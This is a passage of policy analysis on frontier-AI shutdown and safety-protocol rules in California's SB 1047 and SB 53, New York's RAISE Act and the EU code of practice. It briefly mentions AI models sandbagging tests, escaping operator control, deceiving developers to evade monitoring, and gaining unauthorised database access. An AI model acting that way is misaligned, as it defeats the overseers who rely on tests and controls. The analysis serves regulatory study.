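The earliest drafts let some developers avoid the shutdown duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analysed the March draft, described a "positive safety determination", which a developer made if it could reasonably rule out that a model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. Only developers that could not make this determination needed a shutdown capability (the analysis called it a "kill switch") and a protocol.

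In the draft of 16 April, the California Legislature renamed this route a "limited duty exemption". A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith could still comply if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. This rule was narrow, but it had a fixed trigger and a condition for restarting. The Assembly committee removed it in June when it abolished the exemption. From then on, the bill required every developer of a covered model to have a shutdown capability and a protocol.

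The testing requirements became looser. The April draft required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results" sufficient to rule out a hazardous capability. The final bill required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk. A company could have met that requirement without naming a passing score in its protocol, although it would still have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. The April draft also barred developers from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, whereas the final bill barred only use and release.

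The change from "would require" to "would enact" seems to matter less. The new wording presents a shutdown as part of the developer's plan rather than as an obligation, but the final bill still obliged the developer to implement its plan.

State review weakened when the bill lost its specialist regulator. Under the April draft, a new Frontier Model Division would have received the protocols, reviewed developers' annual certifications and published summaries of its findings. It would also have appointed a committee to advise the Governor on when AI might justify declaring a state of emergency. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in mid-August that Wiener had dropped the Division, removed a perjury penalty and changed the legal standard for developers. Some people thought these changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. The final bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier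 Models to approve regulations and guidance, but did not require any state body to read the protocols.

Private auditors would have partly filled that gap. The final bill would have started annual audits two years earlier than the June version, but given auditors less power. The June version would have required a developer to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model commercially or publicly, so the auditor could in effect have kept the model off the market. Under the final bill, a bad audit would have led to a published report and perhaps a lawsuit, while the model stayed on sale.

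The April draft explicitly allowed courts to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, though they could order deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final bill provided for injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a court might still have ordered a shutdown. Proposals in 2026 revived the idea of government-ordered shutdowns.

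### A vague trigger and a checkable one

Suppose a company's protocol contained this sentence: "We will pause if risk becomes unacceptable." Compare it with the following clause, in which the test and every number are invented for illustration:

> The company runs Test Set C, a fixed set of 40 tasks that involve breaking into computer networks, every 30 days from the start of training and before any new use of the model. If the model completes 8 or more tasks without human help, the duty safety officer orders a full shutdown within 2 hours of the result. Within 6 hours of the order, staff stop the training run and shut down every copy and derivative of the model that the company controls.

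If the model completes 9 tasks and the result arrives at 10 a.m. on 3 March, the officer must order the shutdown by noon. If the officer gives the order at 11.30 a.m., the last copy must stop by 5.30 p.m. An auditor who finds a copy still running at 9 p.m. needs no expertise in network security to report a breach of three and a half hours. The clause meets item (B).

Under the vague sentence, the auditor can't identify a date on which the duty to pause arose. Given the same test result, the auditor might find minutes of a meeting at which executives called the risk serious but acceptable, and nothing in the protocol would rule out that judgment. The auditor therefore can't show whether the company kept its promise.

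The vague sentence also fails item (H) because it gives no detail about the conditions and promises a pause, whereas the item concerns a full shutdown. The invented clause states a condition in detail and uses the bill's own term, but it covers only one danger. A protocol with no other trigger would leave out biological weapons and actual incidents, such as an agent escaping its operators' control between tests. It is debatable whether item (H) required a trigger for every critical harm, but a careful drafter would have assumed that it did.

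A checkable trigger can still be a bad one. If the clause required the model to complete all 40 tasks, an auditor could check it just as easily, but it might never take effect. The bill's main defence against this was item (A), which required the protections to amount to reasonable care. A court judging reasonable care could have considered whether the protocol was worse than those of companies with similarly powerful models, though that comparison would have helped less if every company had chosen a weak threshold. The wording also could not have protected anyone from a model that deliberately did badly on the test.

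The schedule in the invented clause is as important as the threshold, since without it the company could avoid the trigger by not running the test. The clause still lacks a restart condition, which the bill did not require. Writing one is difficult because staff have to run the model to find out whether a repair has worked, and the bill's definition of a full shutdown had no exception for testing. The clause would have to state when the full shutdown ends and testing on isolated computers may begin.

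Item (I) needs the same treatment. "We may update this protocol as our understanding develops" describes no procedure, so it fails. A better clause, again with invented details, might read:

> The board must approve any change to a shutdown condition after reading a written assessment by the safety officer. The company publishes the new text and its reasons 14 days before the change takes effect. The change does not apply to a model that has already met the old condition.

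An auditor could check each step against a document and a date. But the sentence "The chief executive may amend this protocol by signing a new version" would probably have satisfied item (I) as well, because it describes the whole procedure and anyone can verify a signature. Under that rule, the chief executive could have raised the threshold from 8 tasks to 20 at 11 a.m. on 3 March, an hour after the result arrived, and the officer would have had no shutdown to order.

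The company would have had until 2 April to publish the change. The dated records would have shown the auditor and the Attorney General what had happened. The company still could not have used or released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk. So the bill would eventually have exposed this manoeuvre but not prevented it. The last sentence of the invented amendment clause would have prevented it, but the bill did not require such a provision.

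### The objections and the replies

Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, sponsored the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

The longest argument about the shutdown clause was over open weights. The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing models openly. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, similarly warned in a letter to lawmakers, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

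The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition in response. Developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and they did not have to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. The committee promised that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a supporter of the bill, likewise noted that the duty covered only models still under a developer's control, which exempted most open-source models.

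This answered the objection only as it applied to shutdown. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also covered the model's derivatives, including those the developer did not control. A company deciding whether to publish weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with the copies. The committee doubted whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after other people had fine-tuned it. It cited leaked figures, which it called possibly unreliable, suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By comparison, OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 extra examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens.

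*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer from a campaign for the bill, described a new advisory council for supporters of open-source AI. The final bill gave them a seat on the Board of Frontier Models.

Opponents also called the bill vague. The Chamber of Commerce found an earlier definition of full shutdown, with its exceptions for certain licences, "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". It also objected that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, when there was nothing to test. In response, the committee simplified the definition and removed the exemption. Sherman complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". The committee replied that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. That reply was fair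 about process, but Sherman was right that no accepted standard defined a dangerous test score, given how provisional the companies' own thresholds were in 2024. The final bill left "unreasonable risk" to case-by-case judgement, much as other areas of law do with "reasonable care".

The sponsors' side had the least to offer on protecting people and businesses that depend on a model. Sherman's startups would have had no right to notice or a substitute if a developer shut down a model it served to them. The infrastructure clause was the bill's only direct response to the harm a shutdown can do, and the committee's June version did not yet include it.

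The Chamber of Commerce also argued that liability should fall on the user who intends harm, since a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. The final bill partly addressed this objection by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm not caused or materially enabled by the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. The June version required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, while the final bill required reasonable care.

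The largest fines would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could have cost up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used in training, and a later one up to 30 percent, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million minimum. A company whose vague shutdown clause led to no such harm or threat would have risked an injunction but not those fines.

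These rules would have given developers mixed incentives. A court could have counted a good protocol, faithfully followed, in a developer's favour. But a precise trigger is easier to violate than a vague one, and the violation is easier for the Attorney General to prove. Item (B) was meant to remove this advantage of vagueness, but it would have worked only if the Attorney General had been willing to sue over a protocol's wording before anyone was hurt.

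Wiener generally answered the industry by arguing that the bill required little. After the August amendments, he called it a "reasonable, light-touch bill" that would not impede innovation, Fortune (2024) reported. The committee had also argued in June that the requirements were not onerous because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the bill as requiring companies to be able to turn off the models they directly control. Newsom hardly mentioned this requirement in his explanation of the veto.

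Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and pointed to work then under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in California's agencies.

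The point about smaller models was valid but limited. The state could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum. A dangerous model below that minimum would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted. That is a reason to cover more models, but it doesn't show that the duties were wrong for the large ones.

The objection about use is more relevant to shutdown. SB 1047 attached its duties to the model, and a full shutdown would have stopped every use at once, from writing emails to controlling machinery. A law based on use could have required a developer to withdraw a model from dangerous settings and let its other uses continue. But such a law would work poorly if the model itself were acting against its operators, or if thieves were trying to copy its weights.

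In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He thought a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. The message did not criticize the bill's shutdown conditions, its procedure for changing the protocol or its annual audit, and Newsom offered to work with the legislature on another bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation.

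## The California and New York laws of 2025: updates, copies and incident response

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked three experts to advise California on governing frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its report on 17 June 2025. On 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law from the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety protocol, follow it and explain changes to it, but neither requires them to say when they would shut a model down.

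### What the working group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill. It offers eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that companies disclose what they know about their models' risks and other people check it. The most concrete principles call for published information about safety practices, third-party evaluation, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. The report also recommends that any threshold for deciding which companies a law covers be easy to revise or replace.

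The group went further on outside evaluation than California's legislators eventually did. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the group's argument that transparency can reveal only what developers themselves know. Outside evaluators are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer. The argument was mainly for testing models, though the committee also used it to support compliance audits.

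The report set aside AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and many specific kinds of misuse. Its eight principles mention neither a power to shut a model down nor a procedure for changing a protocol. The principle on revising thresholds concerns what a law covers, not when a company would stop. The group accepted that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It used this to support incident reporting, but it is an equally good reason to plan how to stop a model.

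The group also noticed a gap in whistleblower law. A company that releases a model without following its own voluntary safety policy may not be breaking any law, so an employee who sees this may have nothing illegal to report. SB 53 changed that for the largest developers.

### What a framework must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only a "large frontier developer" to have a safety protocol, which it calls a "frontier AI framework". A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies that meet only the computing threshold must still publish a basic report on each model and report incidents.

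The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

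The company must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- defining capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
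- revisiting and updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that staff carry out all of this
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The word "approaches" requires little of developers. SB 1047 would have required a protocol to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to check them. The July draft of SB 53 would still have required a description "in specific detail". The final law uses neither wording. The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards and asks developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

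The item on third parties leaves companies a lot of discretion. A company that had an outside laboratory test every model would satisfy it by describing that practice, and a company that used no outsiders could probably do the same. The company must also summarise, in a report published when it releases a model, how far third-party evaluators were involved. Readers will therefore learn whether outsiders tested the model, but no outsider has to check whether the company followed its framework, because the law doesn't require a compliance audit.

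The law is stricter once the framework exists. The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply. A promise that was voluntary in 2023 therefore becomes enforceable when a company includes it in its framework.

Enforcement under SB 53 also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer a vague shutdown clause to an exact one, and nothing in the statute clearly forbids vague wording. SB 1047's rule on checkable wording was meant to discourage such promises. SB 53's maximum penalty may be too small to influence the lawyers much, since it is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that needs a framework.

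### The missing duty to state shutdown conditions

SB 53 does not mention shutdown, and it does not require developers to state shutdown conditions or to be able to shut a model down.

Three of the ten subjects a framework must cover come close to requiring shutdown triggers. The first is safeguards, but the company need not explain what it would do if they failed. The second is the review before release or extensive internal use, which could lead the company to hold a model back, but only before the model is in wide use. The third is the response to critical safety incidents, and the company decides whether that response includes withdrawing the model.

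An earlier version would have asked more directly. The July amendments, which Wiener accepted, would have required three disclosures relevant to stopping:

- what the developer would do when a model reached each threshold
- whether the developer could "promptly shut down" copies of a model that it owned and controlled
- to the Attorney General, within 15 days, the fact that a model had reached one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time

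The second requirement was only a disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require a developer to be able to shut down its models. The bill also exempted published weights from the disclosure requirement.

The third would soon have mattered. The committee quoted Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the company said the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both companies expected, or thought it possible, that a model would reach the full threshold within months. Under the July text, the state would have received a report when a model reached it.

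All three disclosures were removed before the final vote. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill's backers narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030. Under the July text, the auditors would have judged whether the company had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support a meaningful conclusion. The clarity check would have partly replaced SB 1047's rule on checkable wording.

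### How a company may change its framework

The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 had the same 30-day period but did not require a justification, so the later law is stronger on this point.

A published justification lets employees, journalists and rival companies compare the stated reason with what they know. The law also forbids a company from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the reason does not have to be a good one, so a company could apparently comply by writing "We have concluded that the previous threshold was too cautious."

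The statute does not define "material", specify who must approve a change, or require advance notice. The framework must cover "any criteria that trigger updates", and the word "any" seems to allow a company to have none. A company could meet the requirement to describe its approach either by committing to revise its framework within two weeks of a serious incident or by promising to revisit it "as the science develops".

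SB 53 therefore does not clearly prohibit what the invented chief executive did when he raised a shutdown threshold an hour after a bad test result. If the framework let the chief executive amend it by signature, the company could claim that it had followed its own rules. The Attorney General might reply that the published version bound the company until it posted the new one. The statute does not settle the point. It also lacks SB 1047's ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

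SB 53 requires even less for changes in how a model is used. A company must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and its framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. Raising a limit on prompts or connecting the same model to new tools may not count as modifying the model. In that case, SB 53 would not require a new assessment, although a company could promise one in its framework.

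### Incident reports and other papers for the state

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident under SB 53:

- unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

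Only the last of these incidents can occur before anyone is hurt. If thieves copied a model's weights and did nothing with them, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the July draft of SB 53 covered unauthorised access whether or not anyone was injured. The narrower definition spares companies from reporting minor break-ins, but it also means they need not tell the state about a stolen model while there may still be time to act. A decision to shut down a model does not count as an incident either.

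The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The July committee preferred this arrangement because emergency authorities can respond faster than the Attorney General, who was due to receive the reports at the time.

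The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer does not have to state whether it stopped the model, how long that took or what would allow a restart. OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, but the law does not give it power to order a developer to shut down a model. From 2027 it will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary, which will let readers count incidents but not identify the companies whose responses failed.

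Developers also send OES confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they tell OES in writing that they will follow "another reasonable schedule". The July draft would have made the assessments public.

SB 53 requires a company to publish its framework on its website, where officials can read it like anyone else, but not to send it to any agency. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed passages for five years. SB 1047 would have entitled the Attorney General to the full text on request. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so an Attorney General who suspected that a redaction hid a weak threshold would have to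 obtain the text by other legal means.

Employees may be the main check on compliance. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law and report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, which closes the gap the working group identified, so a safety engineer who knew that managers had ignored a written trigger could report it with legal protection. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the complaints with officers and directors each quarter. An engineer in the sales department would not be covered by these clauses, though California's general whistleblower law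 might still apply.

Smaller developers must report critical safety incidents, but the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers.

### New York's RAISE Act, version by version

New York's law changed so much between introduction and final signature that descriptions from 2025 are unreliable guides to it.

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the first version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) on 5 March 2025. It copied much of SB 1047, including a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a requirement for wording that a third party could check. But it left out SB 1047's items on shutdown conditions and the procedure for modifying the protocol. The developer would have had to review the protocol yearly and republish it after "any modifications", whether or not they were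 material, with no deadline and no duty to give reasons.

The audit was the strongest part of that text. It closely followed SB 1047's annual compliance audit and would have begun when the law took effect or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the auditor's report, sent the same copy to the Attorney General, and let them see the full report on request.

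In S6953-A, a later print of the bill, the New York State Legislature kept the audit requirement but redirected copies of the protocol and the audit report to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The division could see the full texts except for anything federal law required the developer to withhold. The legislature also replaced penalties tied to training costs with penalties capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

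Both houses passed a later version of the bill, the B print, in June 2025. It kept those caps, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives as the figures before the final amendment. In July, California's Assembly committee wrote that New York's bill required independent audits, and used this to argue for adding audits to SB 53. But the committee cited the A print, so its account doesn't show that the version that passed still required them.

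Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the basis of agreed changes. New York makes such changes through a chapter amendment, a second law that revises the first soon afterwards. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026, the Assembly followed in March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The final form of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes much of the new text as California's, with several of New York's own provisions preserved.

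New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck went through the amended text section by section and found the two states' framework requirements nearly identical. A developer must describe how it "handles" the ten subjects in New York and how it "approaches" them in California, a difference Gluck thinks may not matter in practice. The yearly review, the 30-day rule for material modifications and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger are also the same. Gluck lists no shutdown duty or audit requirement in either law.

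The differences mostly concern the regulator. New York developers must report an incident to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. If a company discovered a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its report would be due in New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March and in California by 16 March. A company subject to both laws will in effect work to New York's deadline.

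A large developer must also file a statement with the department naming its owners and three points of contact, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the programme's running costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Violating the law's main duties can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. New York's Attorney General can also seek an injunction, so a court could in principle order a company to honour any shutdown trigger in its framework. SB 53 mentions only financial penalties.

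The power to make rules may matter most. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law gives this power to a new office within the department. The office might be able to ask for fuller incident plans or clearer thresholds without a new statute, though a developer could challenge rules that went beyond the existing text. New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protections, so its officials will have fewer insiders to alert them.

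### The three texts side by side

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown conditions | Detailed description, plus the ability to shut down | None | None |
| Response plan | No separate item; incident reports within 72 hours | How the developer approaches incidents; reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | How the developer handles incidents; reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
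| Change procedure | Detailed description; changed text published within 30 days | Approach to updates and any triggers; changed text and reasons published within 30 days | Same as SB 53 |
| Review interval | Yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Copies to the state | Redacted protocol to the Attorney General; full text on request | Framework on the company's website only; incident reports and internal-risk summaries to OES | Framework on the company's website; incident reports, internal-risk summaries and ownership statements to the Department of Financial Services |
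| Outside compliance audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |

Illinois has since gone further than either state on audits.

### Disclosure, prescription and the level of detail

Supporters of these laws defend their modest requirements as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published on 10 November 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may fix ineffective rules in place if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, so that later policy can draw on it.

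The early company policies support part of this argument. Anthropic called its 2023 autonomy tasks placeholders, and OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. A legislature that had written either into law would have been enforcing standards that the companies themselves expected to replace. The working group also hoped that published and verified practices would start a "race to the top", since a company that did less than its rivals would attract scrutiny.

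The Carnegie study leaves open how much a framework must disclose. It lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The statute gives the state few ways to set the level of detail. The Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the legislature, and OES may write rules only to accept equivalent federal standards for incident reporting. The Attorney General could sue a company for failing to publish a "compliant" framework and ask a court to decide how much detail the law requires. Until that happens, companies will largely decide for themselves, though New York's rulemaking office may set a standard before then.

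Critics respond that disclosure without verification requires too much trust. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared such disclosure to letting students grade their own exams. Opponents of mandatory audits pointed to a shortage of qualified auditors, missing standards and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. The committee replied that a legal requirement would help create the profession, and the requirement's 2030 start date would have given auditors four years to prepare.

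The objection that auditing is immature is stronger for model evaluations than for compliance audits, which depend mainly on access to a company's records and staff. But auditors can check compliance only if the protocol is precise enough, and SB 53 does not clearly require that precision. If legislators added only an audit requirement to the current law, auditors would have little to check at companies with vague protocols.

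Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that, even with SB 53, California still needs to strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The second need arises from the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which may not cover a break-in by a model if nobody is injured. The authors are well placed to know what the law was intended to do, but not all of them are distant from the companies it governs. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 working group, has since joined Anthropic, one member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI, and another author now works at OES. The study states that they completed their work on it before moving.

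The argument for disclosure over prescription is a good reason not to write a fixed shutdown trigger into law, but it does not explain why California dropped the July clause. That clause would only have required a company to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the models it controlled, and a company could have complied by answering that it could not.

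## The European code of practice, 2025 to 2026

The EU AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, took effect on 2 August 2025, eight weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. The Act states these rules broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail, including when a company should hold back or recall a model. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules since August 2026.

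### The law and the code

The heaviest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could seriously affect the EU market, public safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Providers, as the Act calls developers, must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the duties on general-purpose models.

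The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet Article 55. Following the chapter helps a company show that it complies, but is not "conclusive evidence" that it does.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had said it would not sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

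The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, for signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code. Other companies must show compliance in another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company may withdraw its signature at any time.

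### What the framework must contain

Each signatory writes a safety protocol, which the chapter calls a Safety and Security Framework. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. The framework describes the company's safety measures in general terms and must also contain:

- the company's risk tiers, or other criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons
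- the protections it would need at each tier
- an estimate of when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far
- the points at which it will run lighter tests, set for example by time, computing power or user access
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence a decision to proceed
- who is responsible for managing the risks
- how the company updates the framework and approves the new version

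The company must set tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes losing the ability to shut a model down. It must define each tier by what a model can do, make it measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.

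The requirement for measurable tiers resembles SB 1047's rule on checkable wording, which SB 53 dropped. But the chapter requires only a "high-level description" of most measures in the framework. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, drafted an example framework from the code and SB 53. It interpreted "high-level description" to include how the company will identify, analyse and reduce each risk, though a company could read the phrase more narrowly.

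The chapter also requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A threshold could therefore in principle fall short of the code even if every company used it.

### When the risk is not acceptable

A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires it to do three things before proceeding:

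- keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary"
- add safety or security measures
- identify and analyse the risks again, and decide again whether they are acceptable

A withdrawal ends the supply of a model, while a recall also tries to reach copies that customers already hold.

Measure 4.2 covers development, so it can require a company to stop a training run, which SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk could not have done. The company can restart only after a new assessment finds the risk acceptable. But the company makes that assessment itself and doesn't need outside approval to restart, whereas the 737 MAX needed regulators' approval to fly again. The measure sets no deadline for stopping and doesn't specify who must give the order.

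### Updates and copies

The company must reassess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its compliance with it, has been or will be materially undermined. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving one of the company's models or a similar model, or safeguards that have become less effective. The reassessment covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any breaches and the reasons for them. The chemical-safety rule requires a similar self-audit every three years.

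Every update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why, with a version number and date. The company still decides who may approve a change.

The company also writes a Model Report for each model, which explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions could work as shutdown triggers, but the chapter requires only an updated report and a new risk assessment if one occurs. The company must also update the report if it materially changes the model's capabilities, tools or uses. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. A developer that connected an old model to powerful new tools would therefore have to reassess it first, which SB 53 may not require.

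The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, receives the documents on the following schedule.

| Document | Deadline | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and each update | 5 business days after the company approves it | None |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market | Only those that national security law requires |
| Updated Model Report | 5 business days after approval; at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Only those that national security law requires |

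A company may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter interim version without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

The public may see much less, because a signatory has to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive passages. California's law, by contrast, requires publication of the framework but gives the state no right to an unredacted copy.

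### Outside evaluators

Outside experts with no financial, operational or management ties to the company must evaluate a model for systemic risks before it goes on the market, and again whenever the company has to repeat the full assessment. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

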